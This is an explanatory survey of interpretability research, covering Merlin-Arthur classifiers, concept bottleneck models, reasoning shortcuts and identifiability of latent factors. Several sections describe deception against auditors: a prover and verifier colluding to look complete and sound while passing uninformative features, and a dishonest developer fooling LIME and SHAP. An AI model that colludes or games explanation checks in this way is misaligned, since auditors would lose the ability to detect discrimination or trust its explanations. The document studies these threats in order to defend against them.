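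When Wäldchen and colleagues left in the two attributes they had otherwise removed, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex to Arthur. The theorem allows this because the attributes are informative about sex. An auditor would see "marital status" given as the reason for a decision and have to judge whether this amounts to discrimination.

Methods that explain a finished classifier do worse on this kind of test. The popular methods LIME and SHAP query the classifier with altered inputs that often look nothing like real records. A dishonest developer can make the classifier discriminate on real records but not on these altered inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues tried their own manipulation on several methods of this type and found them vulnerable.

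They suggest that hiring audits treat the classifier's own past decisions as the ground truth. Completeness is then perfect by definition, and the auditor only has to measure soundness. The features then explain why the employer hired people, whether or not they were the right people to hire.

### Testing the bound on handwritten digits

The second test used handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, with 2 paired against 4 and 6 against 9. The provers could send up to k pixels. When k is small, the same feature often occurs in several images, so precision can be estimated directly. Wäldchen and colleagues searched the collection for every image that contained a feature Merlin had sent, and counted how many belonged to the same class as the image it came from. One feature from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s. A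 result of 13 out of 13 would, by itself, show only that precision is at least about 0.79 with 95% confidence, but the estimate averages over many features.

The experiments used three combinations of provers. In the first, both Merlin and Morgana were optimisers that searched each image afresh for the best pixels. In the second, both were trained networks. The third paired a trained Merlin with an optimising Morgana.

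The measured precision never fell below the bound. The two were close when features were large, but the bound dropped sharply for very small ones. One reason is that Arthur, given few pixels, tends to recognise one digit well and the other poorly. The completeness error depends only on the worse class. If Arthur recognises 95% of the 2s but only 40% of the 4s, the bound is at most 0.4, however precise the features are. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest changing the training so that Arthur does about equally well on both classes.

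The bound was also too pessimistic when a trained Merlin faced an optimising Morgana. Merlin had to choose features for test images using what it had learned from the training images, whereas Morgana could search the test images directly. The bound was tightest when both provers used the same method.

To make this comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues had to assume that κ and α stay within constant limits. They count the result as evidence for this assumption, but the evidence is weak because the bound describes the worst Merlin that a given κ allows. If κ were 1,000 and Merlin happened to send informative pixels, the measured precision would be just as high. The experiment shows that these provers did not exploit a large κ on two pairs of digits, but κ could still be large.

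The close agreement for large features is also less impressive than it looks, because a larger feature is more likely to occur in only one image, which automatically gives it a precision of 1.

### Why the best deception is hard to find

If we cannot show that κ is small, we might show that a large κ is hard to exploit. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) considers a Merlin and an Arthur who collude to appear complete and sound to an auditor while exchanging features that reveal as little as possible about the class.

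In this task, we are given a list of inputs that belong to a class, a list of inputs that don't, a list of features, and which inputs contain which features. We are also given minimum levels of completeness and soundness that Merlin and Arthur can reach on this dataset. They must reach these levels against a perfect Morgana with the lowest possible average precision.

Wäldchen proves that this task is NP-hard by translating another hard problem into it. In that problem, we have a network of people and friendships, and we must find the k people with the most friendships among them. The translation works like this:

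- Each person becomes an input outside the class.
- Each friendship becomes two inputs in the class.
- Both of these inputs contain an honest feature, which occurs nowhere else and has a precision of 1.
- Both also contain a deceptive feature, which occurs in the inputs for the two friends as well and so has a precision of 1/2.

The required completeness is so high that Arthur must accept every feature Merlin sends. The required soundness lets Morgana succeed on k of the inputs outside the class. Merlin can therefore use the deceptive feature for a friendship only if both friends are among the k people. Three friendships between three mutual friends expose three inputs to Morgana, while three friendships between separate pairs expose six. The most deceptive strategy corresponds to the k people with the most friendships among themselves, so a fast way to find it would also solve the friendship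 problem.

A cheat may not need the largest possible deception, but Wäldchen shows that even approximating it is hard if the Dense-vs-Random conjecture is true. He measures deception by how far the average precision falls short of 1. The conjecture is roughly that no fast algorithm can tell a random network from one with an unusually dense group hidden in it. If it is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a shortfall within a factor m^(1/8−ε) of the largest one, where m is the number of features and ε is any positive number.

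This factor grows slowly. Ignoring ε and constant factors, it is 2 for 256 features and 10 for 100 million. If the best deception lowers precision to 0.5, a deception one-tenth as strong would still lower it to 0.95.

In a variant of the task, the pair fixes how uninformative its features should be and tries to minimise the share of inputs on which an auditor could catch it. The factor is then m^(1/4−ε), or about 100 for 100 million features, but the proof relies on a stronger conjecture.

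Wäldchen warns that none of this rules out deception. Completeness and soundness determine the precision of the accepted features as a group. The shortfall from perfect precision can be larger for Merlin's features than for the group by a factor of order m, as in the fish-and-fruit dataset. A hardness factor of m^(1/8) covers little of that gap.

A more basic problem is that these are worst-case results, like those on small sufficient reasons, so a particular dataset may still be easy to exploit. In the fish-and-fruit dataset, the deceptive strategy is obvious. Wäldchen makes the same point about classification, which is NP-hard in the worst case although neural networks do it routinely. His statement that Merlin's features "will be far from uninformative" is therefore stronger than his theorem supports.

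Another obstacle to cheating, he says, is that a code learned from training data also has to work on new inputs. For a stronger result, he proposes proving that deception is hard on typical datasets and studying how features are distributed in real ones.

### Sending concepts instead of pixels

Pixel features scale badly. In Turan and colleagues' experiments, a Merlin-Arthur classifier that exchanged pixels recognised only 15% of CIFAR-100 photographs from Merlin's features. Their Neural Concept Verifier therefore uses concepts instead. A separate, pretrained model converts the image into a list of numbers, one for each concept, and Merlin and Morgana then choose which of these numbers Arthur receives.

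For photographs, the numbers come from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The vocabulary contains 10,000 concepts taken from image captions, and each prover sends 32. CLEVR-Hans contains computer-generated scenes whose classes depend on combinations of objects. For these scenes, another model detects the objects, and each prover sends 12 concepts. COCOLogic contains photographs whose classes follow logical rules about what they show. The table gives average scores as percentages.

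| Images | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | Ordinary network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 classes | 96.6 | 99.99 | 98.9 | 100 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 classes | 97.6 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 100 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 65.8 |

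A classifier can achieve high soundness by abstaining, as the pixel results for photographs show, so the improvement in completeness matters more. The game is only partly responsible for that improvement, because CLIP had already learned a lot about photographs and the ordinary networks in the comparison did not use CLIP.

The precision bound provides little information about these photographs. Turan and colleagues point out that two images almost never match exactly on 32 continuous scores. Since a feature in the theorem consists of exact values, nearly every selection matches only one image and so has a precision of 1, whether or not the concepts explain anything.

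They also claim that κ is at most the number of active concepts in an input, but this is false when Merlin sends several concepts at once, because every combination then counts as a separate feature. As in the example of the all-red image, κ can then be as large as the number of combinations, which is 924 for six concepts out of 12. With 32 concepts out of 10,000, there are more than 10⁹² possible combinations per image.

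Turan and colleagues also tested whether the game reduces reliance on misleading cues. They used a version of CLEVR-Hans in which some attributes go with certain classes in the training images but not in the test images. For example, the large cubes of one class might always be grey in training. They compared the verifier with an ordinary network that used the same concepts, and measured how much accuracy each lost when the cue disappeared.

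| Training images without the cue | 3 classes: ordinary | 3 classes: verifier | 7 classes: ordinary | 7 classes: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.7 points | 5.2 points | 7.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 1% (105 images) | 4.3 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 5% (525 images) | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% (2,100 images) | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With no clean images, the verifier did worse than the ordinary network on three classes and slightly better on seven. With some clean images, it did better on both. This fits the theory, because Morgana cannot expose a cue that never occurs with the wrong class, as with the photo agency's name. A hundred or so counterexamples make it possible for her to expose the cue.

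### Documents as evidence for a language model

The same game can test whether a language model uses the documents it receives. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model is meant to answer from them. But the model may ignore the passages and answer from memory, or guess when they don't contain the answer.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as Arthur. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of a passage. To decide what to hide, they mask one sentence or word at a time and record how the probabilities of Arthur's answers change. Merlin keeps what supports the correct answer, while Morgana tries to leave text that leads Arthur to a wrong one. This takes one run of the model per sentence or word, instead of one for every possible selection.

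Arthur trains on the original passage and both altered versions, without knowing which is which. On Morgana's version, training rewards either the correct answer or a refusal. Morgana produces unanswerable questions from answerable ones, so nobody has to write them by hand.

The table gives results in per cent for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three sets of questions. Completeness and soundness are measured only on questions that the model answers correctly from the full passage.

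| Questions | Training | Accuracy, full passage | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | ordinary fine-tuning | 81 | 99 | 84 |
| | Merlin-Arthur | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| HotpotQA | ordinary fine-tuning | 84 | 99 | 24 |
| | Merlin-Arthur | 86 | 93 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | ordinary fine-tuning | 62 | 98 | 92 |
| | Merlin-Arthur | 62 | 100 | 85 |

The improvement on HotpotQA is notable because all its questions have answers, so ordinary training never teaches the model to refuse. On TriviaQA, however, the method did not improve soundness over ordinary fine-tuning for any of the three models tested.

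Deiseroth and colleagues convert these error rates into a lower bound on how much information the answer takes from the passage. Their formula omits κ, α and the class imbalance from the Merlin-Arthur bound, which amounts to setting all three to 1. If completeness and soundness are both 90%, their formula gives 0.28 bits. The original bound would give 0.14 bits with κ/α = 2, and almost none with κ/α = 5.

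The original theorem also doesn't apply directly. It concerns two classes of inputs, and its proof relies on Morgana finding Merlin's features in inputs of the other class. Deiseroth and colleagues use "correct answer" and "any other answer" as the two classes. These are properties of the model's output, so a question with its passage has no opposite class to compare with.

Some published scores do not match the formula. Before training, Qwen3-4B had a completeness of 97% and a soundness of 92% on SQuAD. The formula gives a score of about 0.51 for these values, but the results table lists 0. The two error rates are useful measurements, but the scores derived from them are not certificates.

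Parcalabescu's later post for the German company Aleph Alpha, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, defines soundness more strictly. Arthur must refuse to answer when given Morgana's version, because a correct answer without the evidence probably comes from memory. This removes a weakness in the original theory, which assumes that Arthur has no information other than the feature.

A weak Morgana can make the score too low or too high, although Parcalabescu also argues that it can only make the score too low. That happens when Morgana accidentally leaves the evidence in and Arthur answers correctly, which counts against Arthur under the strict definition. But if Morgana overlooks a selection that would have produced a wrong answer, the error goes uncounted and the score is too high. The factor α is meant to correct for these missed selections.

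The company also tried the method on German environmental law, using the case file for a hydrogen pipeline. One question was whether the project qualified for an exemption from nature-protection bans. The file mentioned an overriding public interest in such pipelines, but to support a different request, so the correct response was that the file did not settle the question. Of 100 such questions, 22 had no answer in the file.

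A model with 30 billion parameters recognised 20 of these 22 questions after Merlin-Arthur training, compared with 11 after training on the same data without the method. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16, and its successor Opus 5 only 6. With so few questions, the lead over Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but the improvement from 11 to 20 is less likely to be.

Overall, the Merlin-Arthur model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15. But Opus 4.8 was the most accurate system in the comparison, so the Merlin-Arthur model must have refused at least ten questions that the file did answer. These are a company's figures for its own product, from a single run of each system.

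### Proving each answer to a fixed verifier

In all these experiments Arthur is a trained network, so its soundness is measured only on one test set and against one Morgana. The alternative is to use an untrained verifier whose soundness can be proved mathematically. Turan and colleagues mention *self-proving models*, which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2024. These models use interactive proofs to let a verifier formally check whether their outputs are correct.

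The greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how such a check can work. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and supplies 3 and −2 as a proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be larger than 6.

If the model had answered 3, no proof could have passed, because every such combination of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6. The same reasoning applies to all pairs of positive whole numbers, so the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, whatever model produced it and however unusual the input. This guarantee doesn't depend on κ, α or a test distribution, so distribution shift cannot weaken it.

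How often the model produces an acceptable proof has to be measured, and the rate can fall on unfamiliar inputs. But the user notices every failure, because the verifier rejects the proof. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tests ten leading language models as provers on a benchmark called MERLIN-BENCH. The models often struggled to construct a proof in the required form, even when they could find the evidence for it. They needed access to tools to get practical results, and instructions on writing formal proofs also helped.

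We can use a fixed verifier only where we have a formal definition of a correct answer. In the pipeline case, a program could check that a quoted sentence appears in the file, but not whether that sentence makes the exemption necessary, because nobody has written a formal rule for that.

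## Networks that must decide through named concepts

A Merlin-Arthur classifier shows which part of an input its answer rests on, but people still have to work out what that part means. A concept bottleneck is an attempt to settle the meaning in advance. It is a layer of named quantities that people understand, and every decision must pass through it. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. A network for recognising birds would work like this:

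1. A concept predictor turns a photograph into a short list of scores, such as one for "black wings" and one for "hooked beak".
2. A label predictor receives only these scores and returns the species.
3. A person who notices a wrong score can overwrite it and run the label predictor again.

In the standard version, the training examples have labels for the concepts as well as for the class. Designers often train both parts together by minimising a weighted sum, as *Tree of Concepts* (2026) does for clinical data:

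concept error + λ × label error.

A larger λ gives more weight to the right class relative to the right concepts.

### What the architecture guarantees

The label predictor receives only the concept values, so two inputs with the same concept values must get the same label. This guarantee needs no condition on the world. But it doesn't imply that the unit the designer named "black wings" actually measures wing colour.

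*Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) separates these two claims in an experiment on stars whose brightness varies. The data are 18,000 stars from the Gaia space telescope, split equally among six classes. The 12 concepts include the period and amplitude of the variation and the star's colour. In the simpler set-up, the catalogue supplies the concept values and the network only has to predict the class from them.

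| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (500 decision trees) | 99.8% |
| Bottleneck with four learned numbers per concept | 99.1% |
| Ordinary network | 95.8% |
| Bottleneck with one number per concept | 94.4% |
| The same, with a linear label predictor | 90.7% |

Yin attributes the 5.4-point gap between the main bottleneck network and the best tree-based methods to the guarantee that decisions depend only on the named concepts. However, the random forest received only the same 12 quantities, so its decisions have the same guarantee. An astronomer can also change one of its inputs and run it again. The "ordinary network" is a larger version of the bottleneck network. The gap therefore shows how well different methods fit the same 12 numbers. When somebody else supplies the concepts, the guarantee need not reduce accuracy.

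Correcting concepts is also harder than it sounds. By correcting one or two concept values, Yin could fix 58 of the bottleneck network's 157 misclassifications. But Yin took each corrected value from the average for the star's true class, which an astronomer still classifying the star doesn't know. The astronomer would have to measure the quantity again.

### Leakage

Suppose the score for "black wings" is 0.91 for every crow and 0.93 for every raven. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the label predictor can use the second decimal to separate the species. A concept unit that carries information about the class beyond the concept's meaning is said to have *leakage*. Joint training encourages leakage because leakage lowers the label error while barely raising the concept error.

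High concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue more generally that a unit that predicts a concept may also contain a lot of other information. They add a training penalty that pushes each unit to keep only what is relevant to its own concept. This should reduce leakage but can't guarantee that none remains.

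One way to measure the problem is to replace the network's concept values with the true ones. If the label predictor really used the named quantities, accuracy should not fall. Yin tried this with a second network, which had to work out the concepts from each star's light curve, a record of its brightness over time. On 2,500 stars, the network was right 92.9% of the time with its own concept values. Noise in those values reduced this to 52.7%, and replacing all the noisy values with the true ones raised it only to 68.5%. The true concepts thus left the network 24 points worse off than its own version of them. (Yin reports that the correction recovered 73.7% of the lost accuracy, but that figure is 68.5 divided by 92.9. It recovered 15.8 of the 40.2 lost points, or 39%.)

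Leakage may not explain the whole difference. A concept predictor that is often uncertain tends to output values close to the average, and a label predictor trained on those may make errors on the true values, which are more extreme. Either way, the names didn't describe what the label predictor was using. The network's values for colour, mean brightness and period were close to the true ones, but it had received all three as inputs. Among the concepts it had to derive from the curve, its values explained 67% of the variation in amplitude, 37% in one measure of the curve's shape and 4% in another.

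Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a different measurement. They train several networks separately with the same list of concepts, then combine the concept predictor of one with the label predictor of another. A code hidden in the second decimal is unlikely to work after the swap, so accuracy should drop. But the test can miss a code that both networks learn from the same flaw in the data.

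The Gaia data contain a flaw of this kind. For three of the six classes, the catalogue lacked the quantities that describe the curve's shape, and Yin filled the gaps with constants, so a constant revealed that the star belonged to one of those three classes. Replacing the constants with random values taken from other stars lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. This drop probably understates the problem, because the concept for the period's certainty was also constant in those three classes, and the test left it unchanged. Leakage can therefore occur even when the network has no part in producing the concept values.

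The named concepts did help explain why the classifier failed on data from another survey, OGLE, where its accuracy was 17.5%, about the same as guessing. Yin found the concepts whose distributions differed most between the surveys. The largest difference was in the certainty of the period, which the two datasets define by different formulas. But this comparison needs only named inputs, so it works equally well for a random forest. Finding the cause also didn't fix the bottleneck network, which reached only 53.3% after further training on OGLE data, while the forest reached 96.3%.

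### Right labels from wrong concepts

Some designers avoid the need for concept labels by fixing the rule that maps concepts to classes in advance and training on class labels alone. Such systems, which combine a network with explicit rules, are called *neuro-symbolic*. For example, a driving system might have the rule that the car must stop if the light is red or there is a pedestrian.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies *reasoning shortcuts*, which are concept predictors that do as well as possible on the labels while giving their concepts the wrong meaning. For example, a self-driving car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse its concept predictor in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

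The smallest example has two bits and the rule that the label is 1 if exactly one of them is on. A network that gets both bits wrong every time gets every label right:

| True bits | Label | Bits the network outputs | Label from those bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

More training data cannot help, because the table already covers every case.

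Marconato and colleagues count such solutions exactly. Let g be the true concept values, α(g) the values the network outputs for them, and β the rule. The network gets every training label right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The number of perfect solutions is the number of maps α that satisfy this equation. One of them is the correct map, which leaves every g unchanged, and the others are shortcuts. This holds when each input determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label. Under the same conditions, if a system applies its rules by probabilistic logic, every other perfect solution is a random mixture of these maps. So if only the correct map satisfies the equation, such a system has no shortcuts.

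With two bits, each of the four inputs can map to either of the two pairs that have the same label, which gives 2⁴ = 16 maps. The theorem shows how much various extra requirements would help:

| Extra requirement | Maps that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Different inputs must give different concept values | 4 |
| The network must also predict whether at least one bit is on | 4 |
| Each output may depend only on its own bit | 2 |
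| Each output depends only on its own bit, and the network also predicts whether at least one is on | 1 |
| Each output depends only on its own bit, and one example has a correct label for its first bit | 1 |

A designer can impose the second row by training the network to reconstruct the input from its concepts, provided that it keeps them separate from style, such as handwriting. But flipping both bits still passes this test, because it keeps different inputs different. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules, and a designer has to add something that breaks the symmetry. A single concept label can be enough if the architecture already rules out most other maps. If some combinations of concepts never occur in training, the equation has to hold in fewer cases, so more shortcuts satisfy it.

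The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Marconato and colleagues trained three neuro-symbolic systems to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair. Among models that predicted the sums almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. When the systems had to read each digit separately, no such model learned one. This is easy to prove if the same network reads both digits. For example, the network must give two 3s the same value, and since the values add up to 6, each must be 3.

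Reading digits separately wasn't enough when training used only 16 of the 100 pairs, each with both digits even or both odd. For example, if a 2 only appears with a 6, the network can read them as 3 and 5. The next table gives scores out of 100 for labels and concepts. DeepProbLog builds the rules into its answers, while the other two systems only penalise violations during training. The "even use" penalty pushes a network to use all ten digit values about equally often.

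| Added to the class labels | DeepProbLog: labels / concepts | Semantic Loss: labels / concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: labels / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 / 0.1 | 99 / 0.2 | 98 / 0.3 |
| Concept labels | 85 / 0.1 | 99 / 22 | 98 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels, even use | 92 / 88 | 99 / 42 | 98 / 99 |
| Concept labels, even use, reconstruction | 95 / 96 | 100 / 47 | 98 / 99 |

No single remedy worked for all three systems. Training on a second task worked better in another experiment, which used only three pairs of digits. Networks that learned only to add had concept scores of zero, while those that learned to add and multiply scored above 98.

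For a more realistic test, they used frames from real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and rules that lead to four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71 on actions but only 39 on concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the action score to 68. Part of the problem was that annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many frames where the car could turn left, and the network learned to do the same.

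*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) points out that a network should at least be uncertain about its concepts when a shortcut cannot be excluded. In the two-bit example, a label of 1 supports (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally, so each should get a probability of 50%. Many systems cannot represent this distribution because they treat concepts as independent. If each bit is independently on with probability 50%, exactly one is on only half the time, so the predicted label is no better than a guess. Training therefore pushes the network towards one of the two readings, although the data favour neither.

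### Learning the concepts and the rule together

An ordinary concept bottleneck also has to learn the rule, so it can go wrong in more ways. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that classify the sum of two digits as odd or even. With digits from 0 to 4, the paper counts 64 shortcuts if the designer supplies the rule and about 100,000 if the network learns it.

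In one of their examples, the training pairs of digits are even-even, odd-odd or odd-even, but never even-odd. The network can learn a single concept for each digit, 1 for odd and 0 for even, and subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair, but it gives −1 for an even-odd pair, which is wrong.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove when this cannot happen. Suppose the input determines the true concepts, the concepts determine the label, and the label predictor never does better when probability is spread over several concept values. If no deterministic shortcut exists, every network that fits the data as well as possible then has the intended concepts and rule, meaning that they match the true ones up to reordering and renaming, with the rule adjusted to fit. This is an identifiability result, and a later section covers attempts at similar results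 without any labels.

Checking the condition requires counting the shortcuts, which in turn requires knowing the true concepts, the true rule and which combinations occur. Somebody who knows all of this can construct a good test task but has little need to learn the concepts and rule from data.

The theorem predicts what happens in such test tasks. On digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts, a bottleneck trained without concept labels scored 98 for labels, 99 for concepts and 100 for the rule. Its scores, in the same order, were 90, 9 and 54 on the odd-or-even task, and 99, 19 and 1 on computer-generated scenes with three classes.

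Bortolotti and colleagues then tested how much supervision was needed. They trained a bottleneck on the three kinds of pair in the example above and tested it on the missing kind. "Rule examples" consist of true concept values and their labels, and they train the label predictor directly.

| Concept labels | Rule examples | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
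| none | none | 99 | 1 |
| none | all | 99 | 1 |
| all | none | 97 | 40 |
| all | all | 97 | 97 |

The four networks look almost identical on familiar data. Only full supervision of both parts gave good labels on the new pairs, and even then the learned rule scored only 69 when applied to the true concepts of those pairs. Label-free remedies such as reconstruction did not improve the concepts or the rule, although training the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts stopped it from merging different digits.

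### When changing one concept would change another

Overwriting a concept shows what the label predictor would return if that value were different and all the others stayed the same. This is appropriate when a person corrects a mistake, but when someone asks what would have happened if the world had been different, the other concepts may change too.

In May 2025, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim proved in *From Black-box to Causal-box* that even perfect concepts may not determine the answer to this second kind of question. Their example is a network that rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. If a photograph shows a person with both, whether the network would still have rated the face as attractive had the person not smiled depends on whether the cheekbones would still have looked high.

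Suppose cheekbones look high in 60% of smiling faces and 30% of other faces. Two different worlds fit these figures:

- How the cheekbones look with a smile may be unrelated to how they look without one. The chance that they would still look high is then 30%. (Hwang and colleagues print 0.2, but their probabilities give 0.3.)
- Perhaps only people whose cheekbones look high with a smile can have them look high without one, and half of them do. The chance is then 50%.

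No collection of photographs can decide between these worlds, because nobody is smiling and not smiling at the same moment.

We can fix this by building the label predictor without any concept that the change would affect. Hwang and colleagues prove that this is sufficient and necessary. If the label predictor uses even one effect of smiling, two models can match on all the data and still give different answers for the face without the smile. After leaving out the cheekbones, we can estimate the remaining concepts from the photograph, set "smiling" to zero and run the label predictor. The designer must know which concepts smiling affects, but doesn't need a full causal diagram.

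Omitting these concepts makes the network less accurate, because they carry information. In an artificial dataset of coloured digits, the digit influenced whether a bar appeared at the top of the image. The most accurate network used digit, colour and bar, but gave bad estimates of what would happen if the digit changed. A network that used only digit and colour was less accurate but estimated this effect correctly. For real faces, Hwang and colleagues report that a network using smiling and gender predicts higher attractiveness with a smile. They call this common sense, but nobody can observe the true effect. The method also relies on correct concept values, so a reasoning shortcut would undermine it.

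### Defining interpretability by symmetries

These failures make it harder to say what "interpretable" should mean. In 2026, Barbiero and colleagues proposed four requirements. They state each one as a symmetry, meaning that something stays the same under a transformation, usually a translation between the model's terms and a particular user's.

| Requirement | Meaning | What one can test |
|---|---|---|
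| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the model's output | Whether the user's prediction from a translated input matches the model's translated output |
| Information invariance | A few variables carry everything relevant | Whether the rest of the input adds any information about the output |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's concepts mean the same as the user's | Whether both apply to the same objects, as "black" and "noir" do |
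| Structural invariance | The user can reason about how the model computes | Whether the model belongs to a class of functions the user can handle |

A bottleneck with few concepts meets the second requirement, because the output depends only on them. The designer can meet the fourth by choosing a suitable label predictor. In one of the proposal's examples, a student who can only reason with weighted sums cannot follow the rule that exactly one of two bits is on, but a researcher who knows more kinds of function can. For Yin's stars, restricting the label predictor to weighted sums lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 90.7%.

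Barbiero and colleagues also claim that concept bottlenecks enforce the third requirement by construction, because the model has to use the user's concepts. The shortcut results contradict this, since in the two-bit example the unit named "first bit is on" responds exactly when the first bit is off. The architecture gives units the user's names, but only a comparison on actual objects can show that the units respond to what the user means by those names. Barbiero and colleagues' own test would detect the error if somebody has labelled the objects correctly.

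Some researchers doubt that a general definition of interpretability is possible, since what people find interpretable depends on the person and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four requirements refer explicitly to a user. This answers the objection in principle, but the same model can then meet the requirements for one user and not for another. They also take as given which kinds of function a user can reason about, which a practical test would have to determine.

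### Who supplies the concepts

Concept labels helped in most of these experiments, but they are expensive, and a list of concepts may leave out something the task needs. A bottleneck with an incomplete list either loses accuracy or makes up for the gap through leakage. One remedy is to represent each concept by several numbers, which brought Yin's accuracy close to that of the random forest. However, more numbers per concept can also carry more information unrelated to the concept's name. This was harmless in Yin's most accurate version, because each group of numbers depended on a single catalogue value, but a network that learns its concepts from raw images has no such protection.

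Another reply is to let a pretrained model supply the concepts, as the Neural Concept Verifier described earlier did with CLIP. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, credit this approach with impressive recent performance but see limitations in how it models concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that labels supplied this way may be unreliable.

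Researchers can also take concepts from inside the network they want to explain. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes one such method. Andreas Hotho of the University of Würzburg, who was not involved, expects it to give explanations that are more faithful to the model. The method's developers plan to label more training data with a larger multimodal language model. Concepts taken from the network should at least be ones it uses, but someone or something still has to name them, and the names may not fit.

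Checking supplied labels takes much less work than producing them all by hand. If people label a random sample of 1,000 images, they can estimate how often another model's labels agree with theirs to within about three percentage points. But they can't learn much about rare concepts from an average over all images. If pedestrians appear in 1% of the images, only about ten images in the sample will show them, so the checkers need a separate sample for each concept that matters. They also need to agree on what counts as a pedestrian and label more carefully than the annotators of the driving scenes did.

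## Recovering the factors that generated the data

Concept bottlenecks usually need people to label the concepts. It would be cheaper if a network could find the right quantities in unlabelled data. To study when this is possible, researchers suppose that each input x comes from a few hidden factors z = (z₁, …, zₙ), such as the position and colour of each object in a picture, through an unknown *mixing function* f:

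x = f(z).

A network for recovering the factors typically has an *encoder*, which turns x into a short list of numbers ẑ, and a *decoder* f̂, which reconstructs x from that list. Training adjusts both until the reconstruction matches the input. The factors are *identifiable* if every model that fits the data perfectly recovers the true ones, up to harmless changes such as a different order or scale.

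### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Without further conditions, the factors are never identifiable, because different factors can produce exactly the same inputs. We can scramble the factors in any reversible way and have the mixing function unscramble them before it mixes them (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023, *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*).

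Requiring the factors to be statistically independent looks like a remedy, since most ways of scrambling independent factors make them dependent. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point to rotations of Gaussian factors as a counterexample. Suppose each picture shows a ball whose height z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees (and flipping one sign) gives

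w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Like z₁ and z₂, the new variables w₁ and w₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, which is zero, and because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence. A decoder can draw the ball perfectly by computing the height as (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and the brightness as (w₁ − w₂)/√2. Neither w₁ nor w₂ means anything to a person, but the model that uses them gives every picture the same probability as the model that uses z₁ and z₂, so no number of pictures can provide evidence against it.

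Independent factors with other distributions are not identifiable either if the mixing function can be any nonlinear function, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999. To extend the rotation to these factors, we can stretch each of two factors by its own increasing function until both follow the same bell curve, rotate them, and then undo the stretching. The results are independent and have the original distributions, but each mixes both factors. The stretching is nonlinear, so this doesn't work if f has to be linear.

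Lachapelle and colleagues sort the known remedies into those that add structure to the distribution of the factors and those that restrict the mixing function.

### An extra variable that changes the factors

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) uses a second observed variable u, such as the time of a recording, that affects how the factors are distributed. It trains a network to tell real pairs of x and u from pairs with a randomly chosen u.

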